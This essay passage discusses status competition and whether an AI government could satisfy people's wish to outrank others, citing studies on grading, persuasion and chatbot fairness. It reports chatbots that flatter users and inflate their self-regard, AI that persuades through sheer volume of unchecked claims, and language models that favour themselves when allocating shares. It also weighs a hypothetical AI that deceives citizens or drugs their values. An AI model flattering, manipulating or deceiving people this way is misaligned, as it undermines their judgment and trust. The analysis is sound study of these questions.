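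The table applies their model to five people whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The figures for effort and its cost are averages over many such groups.

| Grades | Status scores | Total effort | Total cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | +4, +2, 0, −2, −4 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Two people above three | +3, +3, −2, −2, −2 | 5 | 6.75 |
| One person above four | +4, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 3.3 | 4 |
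| One | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

An employer who wants effort should choose five grades. But the status scores add up to zero in every row, so the five people's total satisfaction depends only on how much they lose through effort. For them, five grades are the worst of these arrangements and a single grade is the best. Pass and fail can be a reasonable compromise, since passing two people and failing three produces three quarters as much effort as five grades, with about two thirds of the loss in satisfaction.

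The conflict is even clearer when status comes only from pay. If an employer has 100 units of money for ten people, the arrangement that produces the most effort pays the winner 91 and everyone else 1. Each of the others stays because that 1 unit is exactly enough to compensate them for having one person above them.

Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, found that students who care mainly about their rank in class often work harder for an A, B or C than for an exact mark out of 100. When abilities differ widely and the teacher sets fixed score limits for each grade, the best scheme is always coarse and awards fewer As than there are top students.

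Suppose a strong student scores 80 if she doesn't work and 95 if she does, while a weak student can't get above 55. With exact marks, the strong student finishes ahead either way and has no reason to work. If scores of 90 and up get an A and lower scores get a B, she has to work to rank above the weak student. Moldovanu and colleagues point out that the two models differ in several ways. In an earlier version of Dubey and Geanakoplos's paper, students knew one another's abilities, chose only whether to work, and received scores that depended partly on luck.

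Neither paper shows that coarse grades make students more content. Effort is also not always wasted, since a student who works harder for an A may become a better doctor.

*Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao, 2024) examines what is best for the people in the ranking. In its model, a person's status *s* is the share of people below them plus half the share in the same grade. Their satisfaction is *θ* · *s* − *p*, where *θ* is how much they value status and *p* is their effort. If everyone shares one grade, they all have a status of 1/2 and nobody makes an effort.

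Whether this is better than a full ranking depends on how *θ* varies. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Xiao's formulas give an average satisfaction of 0.25 with one grade and about 0.17 with a full ranking. If instead a few people value status very highly, the full ranking can do better. For example, if the share of people above any value *θ* is 1/(1 + *θ*)², a quarter of people have a *θ* above 1 and one in a hundred has a *θ* above 9. The averages are then 0.5 with one grade and about 0.67 with a full ranking. The full ranking is better on average here because it gives the high places to the people who value them most, although people with a low *θ* are worse off.

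A government should be careful with this result, because it depends on which satisfaction formula is right, and the government can't find that out by watching how hard people work. Xiao notes that *θ* can also stand for ability, in which case the formula is Moldovanu and colleagues' formula multiplied by each person's ability. Multiplying someone's satisfaction by a fixed number does not change their choices, so both formulas predict the same behaviour. But it does change the total, because a person with an ability of 9 counts nine times as much as a person with an ability of 1. Without that multiplication, a single grade has the highest total however ability is distributed.

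The best number of grades also depends on how people feel about ties. Xiao considers a more general definition of status, in which sharing a grade with someone can count for more or less than half as much as ranking above them. If people mind only having others above them, sharing a grade with everyone feels as good as being first, so a single grade is always best. If they enjoy only having others below them, sharing a grade with everyone feels as bad as being last, so a full ranking is always best. The evidence suggests that the wish not to be below others is more common than the wish to be above them, which gives a government some reason to prefer fewer grades.

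The same reasoning applies to services that the government regulates. An airline that sells priority boarding usually earns more by adding boarding groups. But if few passengers value their place in the queue very highly and the slowest group is free, passengers as a whole are better off with fewer groups, so limiting the number could help them. Xiao also mentions that American colleges switched to coarse grades such as pass and fail during the COVID-19 pandemic to relieve students' stress.

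Merging grades works only as long as people accept the merged grade as the ranking that counts. University degrees are a discouraging example. According to *Keeping Up With Everybody* (2026), the share of people in wealthy countries who went to university rose from 5 to 50 per cent after the 1960s. A degree then revealed less about its holder, so people competed over which university they had attended, then over postgraduate qualifications, and then over the prestige of particular institutions. If a civil service abolished its hundred grades, officials might similarly start comparing the size of their offices or how often the minister telephones them. Employers who want the ablest applicant also have a practical reason to look for differences that a coarse grade hides.

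### Equal standing as citizens

A government has more control over citizenship than over music or house size. It can rank everybody equally as citizens by giving each adult one vote and the same rights in court.

In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined how people who had lived mostly apart began to compare themselves with one another. They started to gather around a large tree to sing and dance, and each began to look at the others and to want them to look back. The best singer, the most handsome, the strongest and the most eloquent received the most regard, and Rousseau considered this the first step towards inequality and vice. He called the concern for how one compares in other people's eyes *amour-propre*, and distinguished it from *amour de soi*, the care that any animal takes of itself. His villagers had at least four scales to compare themselves on,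 but they still became vain and envious.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau proposed that people who differ in strength and talent become equal by agreement and by law. He added that no citizen should be rich enough to buy another or so poor that he had to sell himself. Otherwise, equal rights would mean little to a tenant who could lose his home for voting against his landlord. John Rawls also thought equal citizenship should be the basis of people's self-respect.

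The political scientist Francis Fukuyama named two desires for recognition in *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). *Isothymia* is the desire to be recognised as other people's equal, and *megalothymia* is the desire to be recognised as their superior. Both words come from *thymos*, Plato's term for the spirited part of the soul. Equal citizenship can satisfy everyone's isothymia at once, because recognising one person as an equal takes nothing from others who want only that. But it can't satisfy megalothymia, because it gives everyone the same status.

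Equal citizenship therefore helps the tenant farmer most when his landlord keeps him at the back door. The government can give him a vote that counts as much as the landlord's and a judge who listens to both of them. It can't make the landlord invite him in, though the landlord may become more polite once he needs the farmer's vote. For people who only want to avoid ranking below others, equal citizenship removes one ranking in which they could, though they may still mind that their neighbour has a bigger house.

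Equal rights do less for the other wishes. The surgeon who thinks hospitals underpay nurses will still think so when nurses can vote, although their votes may help them get a raise. The student who needs to be in the top ten to get into medical school gains an equal right to apply, but the school still has only ten places. If Bram wants to be above Anna, having the same vote as her does not give him that.

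Equal citizenship can also look better than it is because it leaves some people out. In a country that kept slaves, a poor free man may have valued his vote partly because slaves had none. He lost that advantage when the government extended the vote to them. Dworkin's argument gives the government a good reason not to count his loss, because the advantage depended on the belief that others deserved less. Many countries still have residents who can't vote on the laws they live under, and these residents rank below citizens even where all citizens are equal.

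Fukuyama thought that people with megalothymia needed somewhere to compete, and that liberal democracies gave them business, sport, mountaineering and elections. These outlets differ in how much they harm other people. *Some Status Games Are Worth Playing* argues that it is better for ambitious people to aspire to an expensive car or handbag than to become volunteer thought police. Mountaineering also does little harm, because even though only one climber can be the best, people who never wanted to climb lose nothing.

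## Changing what people want or believe about their rank

However many rankings a country has, Bram may still want a larger house than his neighbour Anna's. The government cannot give both of them the larger house, but it could try to change what they want or what they believe about their houses.

The AI government could persuade Bram to care about something else, such as his garden. It could give him a drug that removed his interest in comparing houses, if somebody invented one. It could falsify the land register so that each neighbour believed their own house was the larger one. Or it could fill the rest of the street with artificial neighbours in small houses, so that Anna and Bram both ranked above somebody.

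| Method | It succeeds if | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading them to value other things | They stop minding their rank, and still agree with the reasons after hearing the other side | Little if the reasons are good, some of their independence if they are not |
| Altering the desire directly | The wish goes away and does not return | Something they valued and did not reason their way out of |
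| Letting them believe falsely that they rank high | They feel as they would if it were true, and never find out | The rank itself, and knowledge they need for other decisions |
| Creating artificial inferiors | They are content to rank above these and stop competing with one another | Nothing, unless the inferiors have minds and suffer in their place |

### Whether an AI may correct people's values

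The forum participant who argued that status makes friendly AI impossible also objected to these ways around his argument. In reply to the common claim that people want status only for what it brings, he said that some people treat it as a terminal value, something they want for its own sake, and keep collecting it even when they could exchange it for something else.

He granted that this might be a bad habit that re-education could cure. But he thought an AI that cured it would not be friendly, because a friendly AI's purpose was to serve people's values. Designers of friendly AI had insisted that the machine must never change its own highest goals. That rule would be pointless if the machine could change the human goals it was supposed to serve. He asked any designers who wanted to make an exception for status to explain how the AI would tell a mistaken value from a real one.

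*Ethics is not geometry*, a forum essay, suggests calling a habit of thought a bias if it pushes people's answers in the same direction across many subjects. Many habits are hard to classify this way. For example, extreme depression after becoming paralysed and great happiness after winning the lottery both last only for a time. An AI could treat this adaptation as an error in how people judge their lives or, as the essay does, as part of how they get what they want. The wish to be first is just as hard to classify. It may be left over from life in small bands, but so may parents' love for their children, which few people would want an AI to remove.

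One participant in the debate replied that people change each other's values all the time. He regularly tried to convince others to look for happiness in activities where one person's gain isn't another's loss. He trusted people to persuade one another of this, but he would not want an AI to persuade the whole world. His reply is a good answer to the view that values should never change, but it leaves an AI government very little to do except protect people's freedom to have such conversations. Persuasion also has limits, since moralists have warned against vanity for more than two thousand years without ending it.

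Another participant thought the wish for rank was less fixed than those raising the objection assume. He wrote that people look for the best partner they think they can get, not the best possible one. He added that wider choice may have made people less happy by raising their idea of what they ought to get. If he is right, a government could weaken the wish for high rank by changing what people expect.

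An AI could also inform people and let them revise the wish themselves. Coherent extrapolated volition tries to predict such revisions. If Bram loses interest in having the larger house after learning that his in-laws don't care how big his is, the AI has not corrected his values.

But the AI would choose which facts to mention. It could tell Bram about every unhappy millionaire and never mention that people with higher incomes tend to report more satisfaction. It would not have lied, but it would have largely decided what he concluded. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how selected evidence can mislead. Participants tried to find the rule behind some numbers with a chatbot's help. The 105 who used an ordinary chatbot became 5.4 points more confident on average over three rounds. That chatbot behaved much like one instructed to give examples that confirmed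 the user's guess. People who were instead shown random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guess.

### Persuasion by machines

When Anna tries to persuade Bram to care less about houses, he can argue back, and neither has much advantage. An AI might have a large advantage over him. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

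Compared with the control group, people who talked to ordinary members of the public moved 4.7 points towards the position, and those who talked to elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved 8.3 points. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters chose the topics themselves, researched them for about eight hours on average, and could win up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at spotting false claims. A government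 with such an AI could therefore win people over without having the better case, so the fact that people already persuade one another doesn't justify letting it try.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation some months later. A government that relied on persuasion would probably have to keep repeating it.

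An opinion about a policy is also very different from a wish to outrank people. Bram might change his mind about a tax in 14 minutes, but he may have been comparing himself with others since school. The experiments were not designed to change such wishes, and they did not measure whether people became more satisfied with their lives. They show that machines can change opinions better than experts can, which makes it plausible, but only plausible, that machines could change what people want.

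*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) is more relevant because it is about values. Participants liked a chatbot meant to shift their moral judgments about as much as a control chatbot, and found it about as convincing. The paper presents this as evidence that they were unaware of the influence. The evidence is weak, since a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind and like it anyway, and the comparison covered only 53 people. But if the conclusion is right, people may be unable to object to such influence because they don't know about it.

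### Removing the wish

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster wrote about the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An *adaptive preference* is one that has changed, often without the person noticing, to fit what they can get. Bram has one if he starts to find large houses vulgar the week after the council rejects his application. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want different things.

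Amartya Sen and others have used adaptive preferences to argue that contentment is a poor measure of how well people are doing. If a government measures its success by how few people complain, the low expectations of the servant mentioned earlier count in its favour.

Suppose the tenant farmer and Bram both take the drug that removes comparison. The farmer no longer minds standing at his landlord's back door, but the landlord still treats him as an inferior and could easily stop, so the drug has hidden a justified complaint. Bram, who no longer minds having the smaller house, has only given up something that at most one of the neighbours could have. That seems closer to a man of fifty accepting that he will never win an Olympic sprint.

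Adaptation is therefore much easier to defend when someone wants to be above others than when they want to be treated as an equal. But a government has a reason to use the drug in the wrong cases, because giving it to the farmer is less trouble than confronting the landlord.

The earlier building race shows another problem. Both neighbours built big and ended at −4. Suppose only Bram takes the drug. He builds small and gets 0, because he neither pays for a big house nor minds having the smaller one. Anna builds big, is ahead, and gets 2. Both are better off than in the race, and each now has what they want.

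By the values Bram had before he took the drug, however, his result is −6, which is 2 units worse than the race. He has gained 4 units only if his new values are used. A government that always uses the new values can claim to satisfy anyone, because it can change people until they like whatever they have.

So it matters whether Bram chose the drug. He may wish he didn't care about Anna's house, as a smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes. If he understands what the drug does and takes it freely, the government has helped him fulfill a wish he already had. But if the government puts the drug in the water supply, it has replaced a person who has an unsatisfied desire with one who doesn't, which the forum participant said a friendly AI must not do.

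### The feeling of high rank

People's beliefs about their ranks don't have to be consistent with each other, so everyone in a group can believe they are first. In an earlier example, five people who all valued first place at 20 units had a total satisfaction of 38, whatever their order. If all five believe they are first, and the belief feels as good as actually being first, the total is 100.

To some extent, people already inflate their own rank. They tend to rate themselves above an average peer on desirable traits, which psychologists call the *better-than-average effect*. According to *On being better than average in values*, the effect is strongest for traits that are subjective, abstract, moral or personally important, and people who show such biases tend to have higher self-esteem and better health. But healthy people may find it easier to think well of themselves, so the correlation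 doesn't show that thinking well of oneself improves health.

A government could much more easily let Anna and Bram each believe they are the kinder person than let each believe they own the larger house, because Anna and Bram could measure the houses. If everybody in a town of 10,000 believed they ranked first on something measurable, any of about 50 million pairs of residents could discover the error by comparing their measurements. The government would have to keep people apart or limit the false beliefs to vague traits. People would also act on these beliefs. A student who wrongly thinks she is first in her year may apply only to the most selective medical school and not get a place anywhere.

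The forum participant had an objection that would apply even to a perfect deception. An AI, he argued, cannot study the sensations that come with high status and then produce them in everyone without anyone having low status. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. If a computer program can be conscious, conscious experience depends on computation.
2. Changing the computation therefore changes the experience.
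3. Being zero-sum is one of the formal properties of the value that people place on status.
4. An AI therefore can't remove that property without destroying the value.

The third step is doubtful. Whether a contest is zero-sum depends on how several people's positions are related, not only on what happens in Bram's head. If Bram gets a convincing but false report that his house is larger, his brain may go through the same steps as if the report were true, and he may feel the same pleasure. The argument doesn't show that the feeling must be different.

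A simpler objection doesn't need any theory of consciousness. Bram wanted a larger house than Anna's, and he doesn't have one.

The best-known argument for this objection is Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A person connected to it could have any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and would believe it was real. Nozick thought people would have good reasons to refuse. They want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make up. Someone who wants admiration would similarly want real admirers.

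Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would make people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. A person could use it, like the drug, to become someone who doesn't care about rank. Nozick thought people would not want machines to live their lives for them in this way either.

The example is less decisive than it seems. People may refuse the machine because they are attached to the life they have. A woman who learned that her whole life, including her marriage, had taken place inside the machine might well ask to stay. Some people may also want only the feeling of status. The forum participant's image of a lever that gives people a burst of status fits them fairly well, because someone who presses a lever for the sensation might be just as happy with an imitation.

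A government could ask people in advance whether they want to be told they're ahead even if it isn't true. Someone who says yes has chosen the feeling of being ahead for herself. But if she would be furious to learn about the deception, she has not got what she wanted and has a justified complaint, even if she is cheerful every day and never finds out.

### Flattering chatbots

Chatbots already supply something like this feeling. Many tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how sycophancy affects people, with 3,285 participants in total.

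*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, researchers had 1,083 Americans each talk briefly with one of four assigned chatbots: one without special instructions, one told to validate their views on gun control, one told to question those views, and one that talked about cats and dogs. The other two experiments used more topics and newer models.

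Futurism's *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines* reports that people who had talked to a flattering chatbot were more likely to see themselves as more intelligent, moral, empathic, informed, kind and insightful than average, while people who had talked to a disagreeable one rated themselves lower. These are mostly vague traits, on which people tend to overrate themselves anyway. The conversations were about politics, so a chatbot apparently doesn't have to mention someone's rank to change their opinion of it.

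*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that flattery also made people's political views more extreme, by 2.68 percentage points. That effect came mainly from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from feeling validated. A government that wanted to please people without changing their politics might therefore validate them but leave out the one-sided facts.

But a longer study did not find the same effect on how people see themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person than people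 with the neutral one did (the difference was 0.06 standard deviations). The difference was slightly larger when they compared themselves with particular people in their lives, but it could also be due to chance.

The two studies covered different topics, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured the result at the end of three weeks, while Rathje and colleagues tested the effect of brief conversations. The results may differ because flattery raises people's opinion of themselves only briefly, or because praise for a political opinion makes people feel cleverer than support in a personal crisis does. Nobody has yet run a study that would separate these explanations.

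The three-week study also comes closest of these experiments to testing lasting satisfaction, and its results are not encouraging. People felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot, but their general well-being did not differ from that of people with the other chatbots. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot), though they spent as much time with others as before. The analysis suggests that they were less satisfied because they felt the chatbot now understood them almost as well as their friends and family did. This resembles Marx's small house, which seems smaller once a palace is built beside it, even though the house itself has not changed.

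People may still ask for flattery. When 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make economic and other decisions, some with an ordinary chatbot, which already flattered them, and some with one told to flatter them more. However, participants enjoyed the more flattering chatbot less and found it less useful. The ordinary one also moved their choices away from their first inclinations on average, apparently because it gave them useful information along with the praise. So a government could not make people ever more content just by flattering them more.

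Flattery can also make quarrels worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot or read its replies about a hypothetical one. Those who got the flattering version considered themselves more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. If Anna and Bram each ask such a chatbot about the houses, both may feel superior for a short time and then be harder to reconcile.

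### Artificial inferiors

Another forum participant proposed giving people robots to dominate. He thought even unconvincing robots would greatly reduce the urge to compete with real people, since people feel good about being at the top of a group as small as a gaming club.

If the robots have minds, they occupy the low ranks. For example, three people might rank above seven artificial persons who are tied for last place. If everyone's score is again the number below them minus the number above, the people score 9, 7 and 5, instead of 2, 0 and −2 without the artificial persons. Each artificial person scores −3, so their combined −21 cancels the people's 21 and the total is still zero. The government has satisfied its citizens by creating a lower class, which it can call a success if it counts only humans.

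The AI government might design the artificial persons to enjoy being at the bottom. Then nobody would suffer from their rank, and unlike the drug, this would not take away anyone's existing wishes. It would still mean creating minds whose preferences suit their superiors, much like raising a servant from birth to expect nothing. If the design failed, the artificial persons might be miserable and unable to say so. A forum critic also thought that part of the appeal of dominance is being able to frustrate others, so some people might get little pleasure from outranking someone who doesn't mind.

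If the robots have no minds, nobody suffers from being at the bottom, but the citizens may not feel that they have beaten anyone. Chess players can beat a weak program whenever they like, and they still enter tournaments against other people. Bram would probably care even less about robots, with or without minds, because he wants a larger house than Anna's, and the robots don't change whose house is larger. The robots would help most if he only wanted to avoid being last, but even then he would have to count them as part of his street.

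People at the top of an existing hierarchy might also use political power to block this. The same critic imagined Joe, the president of the world. If everyone has enough to live on and a group of robots to lead, they can ignore Joe, and he will no longer feel like a president. The critic argued that people who are winning in one hierarchy generally want everybody else to be in it too, so Joe and his friends would pass laws to stop people from leaving. The participant who had proposed the robots agreed that such people would need restraining. He thought this would take either strict social control or a very strong tradition that taught people from birth to be content with imitation contests, and he admitted that most people would find the tradition even worse.

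## What a machine could do that a human government could not

Anna and Bram's council may not know how much each of them cares about having the larger house, and Anna and Bram may suspect the council of favouring its friends. An AI government might reduce both problems, but it logically could not give both of them the larger house. How far it could improve on the council therefore depends on how much of people's dissatisfaction comes from the council's ignorance and their distrust of it.

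### Finding out who minds

In an earlier example, being first rather than second was worth 10 units of satisfaction to Anna and 2 to Bram, so both could gain if Anna paid Bram for first place. A council that knew these numbers could arrange the deal.

An AI government could learn far more about such feelings than a council could, because it could talk to each of 10,000 residents for hours and a dozen councillors can't. It might find out that Bram compares his house with Anna's but not with the doctor's, or that he would happily accept the smaller house if he had the better garden.

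However, people have a reason to exaggerate their distress if the government compensates them for it. Suppose Anna and Bram each report how much being first is worth to them, counting being second as 0 before any payment. Whoever reports the higher amount gets the larger house and pays the other person the lower amount.

| Anna reports | Bram reports | Larger house | Payment | Anna ends with | Bram ends with |
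|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Anna | 2 to Bram | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | Anna | 9 to Bram | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 12 | Bram | 10 to Anna | 10 | −8 |
| 8 | 9 | Bram | 8 to Anna | 8 | −6 |

If Anna reports honestly, Bram gains 7 units by reporting 9 instead of 2. But if he reports 12, he wins a house he hardly wants and has to pay 10 for it. Anna can also gain by misreporting. If she expects Bram to report 9, she does better by reporting 8 and taking his money. Each of them then tries to report slightly less than the other, and the larger house may go to the person who cares less about it.

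The council can remove the reason to lie by keeping the payment for itself, as in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If both are honest, Anna pays the council 2 and keeps 8. Bram gains nothing by reporting 9, and if he reports 12, he pays 10 for something worth 2 to him. But this rule gives Bram no compensation. If the council split the payment equally between the neighbours to compensate him, he would receive half of whatever he reported and would have a reason to exaggerate again.

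A fixed price works better. The council could announce that whoever takes the larger house must pay the other neighbour 4, and let them choose. Anna would take the larger house, because being first and paying 4 leaves her with 6, while being second leaves her with 4. Bram would take the smaller house, because being first would leave him with −2 instead of 4. Neither gains by misstating their preference. But the council has to set the price between 1 and 5. Above 5, both neighbours want the smaller house and the money, and below 1, both want the larger house.

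An AI government might estimate a suitable price from what thousands of other neighbours had chosen. Bram can't raise his compensation by lying if it doesn't depend on what he says. But the estimate will be wrong for unusual people, including those who suffer most from a low rank.

The AI could also monitor people instead of asking them how satisfied they are, by reading their messages or measuring how well they sleep. Bram would probably soon learn to complain to his friends in writing. If the machine could read his distress directly from his brain, he could no longer fake it, but he could still brood about Anna's house until he really felt worse. The residents would also have to give up most of their privacy to settle a dispute about house sizes.

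Better information would not help the AI satisfy both neighbours if neither would accept any compensation for giving up first place. Even if the AI knew exactly how much the loser minded, one neighbour would still come second and be dissatisfied.

### Rulers with no rank to defend

Human rulers have relative standing of their own to protect. A minister who narrows pay gaps in the civil service may reduce her own lead in pay, and a mayor may not want anyone to have a larger house than his. An AI government need not want a high rank for itself, so it could redistribute standing without losing any of its own.

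People may also feel less need to please a machine. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the word *domination* for being exposed to another person's uncontrolled power, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could change his mind. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automating the application of laws would help people pass this test. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has a lot of discretion, so people may be careful how they speak to him. Nobody needs to flatter an automated system, because it has no moods.

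One objection is that somebody owns or operates the machine. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad argue that certain algorithms in ride-hailing and food delivery help a company's owners and managers dominate its workers. The operators of an AI government could similarly use it to keep themselves at the top, which would be easier if everyone believed the machine was neutral.

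Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a self-serving rule is better than a self-serving official, because people know the rule in advance and don't have to win anyone's favour. But they don't think this is enough, because a bank's loan algorithm, for example, may simply carry out the bankers' wishes. For automation to reduce domination, they say, the people's representatives must introduce the system, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and the system must consider only factors that everyone can accept.

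These conditions are hard to combine with an AI government that makes the final decisions. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that a second automated system could hear appeals, which keeps human discretion out but leaves open who controls the second system. They also write about machines that apply laws, while an AI government would make the laws. A machine that applies a law on house sizes can treat Anna and Bram alike, but somebody must decide what the law should say about people who want to outrank their neighbours.

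### Albania's AI minister

Albania has publicly tested the promise of an impartial machine. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced an AI minister called Diella. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that he said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption, but that the government gave no details of how people would supervise it. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that Rama later told The New York Times that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where it is hard to keep dealings completely fair.

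The government has since scaled back its promise. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that it will not delegate procurement to Diella alone. On 25 September 2026, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. He said that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can answer for it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). By that standard, Diella is an adviser rather than an AI government, despite its title of minister.

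*Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) alleges that Diella was a cover for a plan to embezzle money. The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates the objection about operators, that a machine that can't take bribes may still be run by people who can. The actress Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, has sued the government for 1 million euros. She says she agreed to be the face of a virtual assistant on a government website, not of a minister. A court in Tirana refused to immediately suspend Diella but allowed the case to proceed, Ta Nea reported in March 2026.

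Elsewhere, governments delegate narrower tasks to machines. Sparks and Jayaram mention cameras that issue traffic tickets, programs that look for fraud and tax evasion, and algorithms for decisions on bail and parole. None of these systems is used to decide how much inequality a country should have. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes public-sector decision tools as high-risk and requires human oversight of them.

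### How AI systems divide money and work

Researchers have let AI systems make such decisions in experiments. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind had people play an investment game for real money. Players started with unequal amounts and could contribute to a shared fund, and a rule then divided the proceeds. The researchers trained an AI to find the rule that would win the most votes. The AI's rule partly made up for the unequal start and penalised players who contributed little. Players preferred it to rules designed by people and to several standard ones.

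This is encouraging because real people voted with their own earnings at stake. But a majority vote can hide how strongly the minority objects, and players in a short game may not care about rank the way they do among their neighbours.

Later researchers gave AI systems more power but often replaced the people with simulations. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model set income taxes for simulated workers. In one test, its taxes raised the simulation's measure of social welfare by 93 per cent compared with the American tax schedule. A search based on a standard economic formula raised it by 114 per cent. These gains depend on what the researchers assumed people want, and if the simulated workers don't compare themselves with one another, the model can't learn from them how to govern people who do.

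In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models each distribute tasks, such as mathematics problems, among 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. Work counted as a benefit, so spreading it evenly was fairer, but giving it to the most able recipients was more productive. The researchers measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one recipient in a large group gets everything. They scored each allocator by multiplying its number of successes per unit of cost by 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

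The table shows the best and worst of the 20 models, together with three simple rules.

| Who or what chose | Equality (1 − Gini) | Successes per unit of cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| A random draw | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| A rule favouring whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| A rule favouring the most productive recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

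The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, perhaps because they are averages over many runs. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put productivity before equality. The table suggests a less flattering conclusion, since the models gave up a lot of equality but achieved only about half the productivity, or less in many cases, of the simple rule aimed at productivity. Fifteen of the 20 models scored below a random draw, and none beat the rule of giving the next task to whoever had received the fewest.

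Threats and temptations in the instructions also made the models distribute work more equally. So the claim that nobody can influence a machine by pleading with it may not hold for language models. If Bram learns which words work, he has a new way to compete with Anna.

### How language models and people judge a fair share

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models with people who had answered the same questions in a 2007 study. The models had to find the fairest way to divide a few objects, and sometimes money, among people who valued them differently. Each model answered each question 100 times. One question involved dividing three objects and 5 units of money among three people, here called Anna, Bram and Carla.

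| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Anna | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Value to Bram | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Value to Carla | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose Anna gets object 1, Bram gets object 2 and the money, and Carla gets object 3. Each person values their own share at 45, so they are equally satisfied. But Carla would rather have Anna's object, which is worth 50 to her. If the money goes to Carla instead of Bram, the values are 45 for Anna, 40 for Bram and 50 for Carla. Nobody now prefers another person's share, which economists call *envy-freeness*, but Bram is less satisfied than the others.

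Of the human respondents, 55.1 per cent chose the division with equal satisfaction and 12.7 per cent chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose equal satisfaction in 8 per cent of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never chose either division. In another question without money, about a third of the people chose the perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did.

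The difference matters for people who mind being below others, because they may want equal satisfaction more than a guarantee that they wouldn't want to swap shares with anyone. However, GPT-4o and Claude usually picked the equal division when given a list, so the models' answers don't reveal a settled preference for inequality. The models may have failed to work out that division themselves. They also made errors in comparing numbers, and they are now old.

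Some of the results cast doubt on their impartiality too. Changing the order in which the question listed the people or objects could change who got what. When Gemini played one of the recipients in one question, the value of that person's share in its most common answer rose from 52 to 97. In another role, GPT-4o cut its own share from 60 to 20. The human respondents' answers did not change significantly when they had a stake.

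*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, but asked them to judge shares, not to divide anything. The models and 150 people were asked to imagine being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Some saw only their own share, while others saw everyone's. In comparable cases, people accepted their share 80 per cent of the time when they saw only their own and 86 per cent when they saw everyone's, which is not a significant difference. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33 per cent of shares when it saw only its own and 19 per cent when it saw everyone's.

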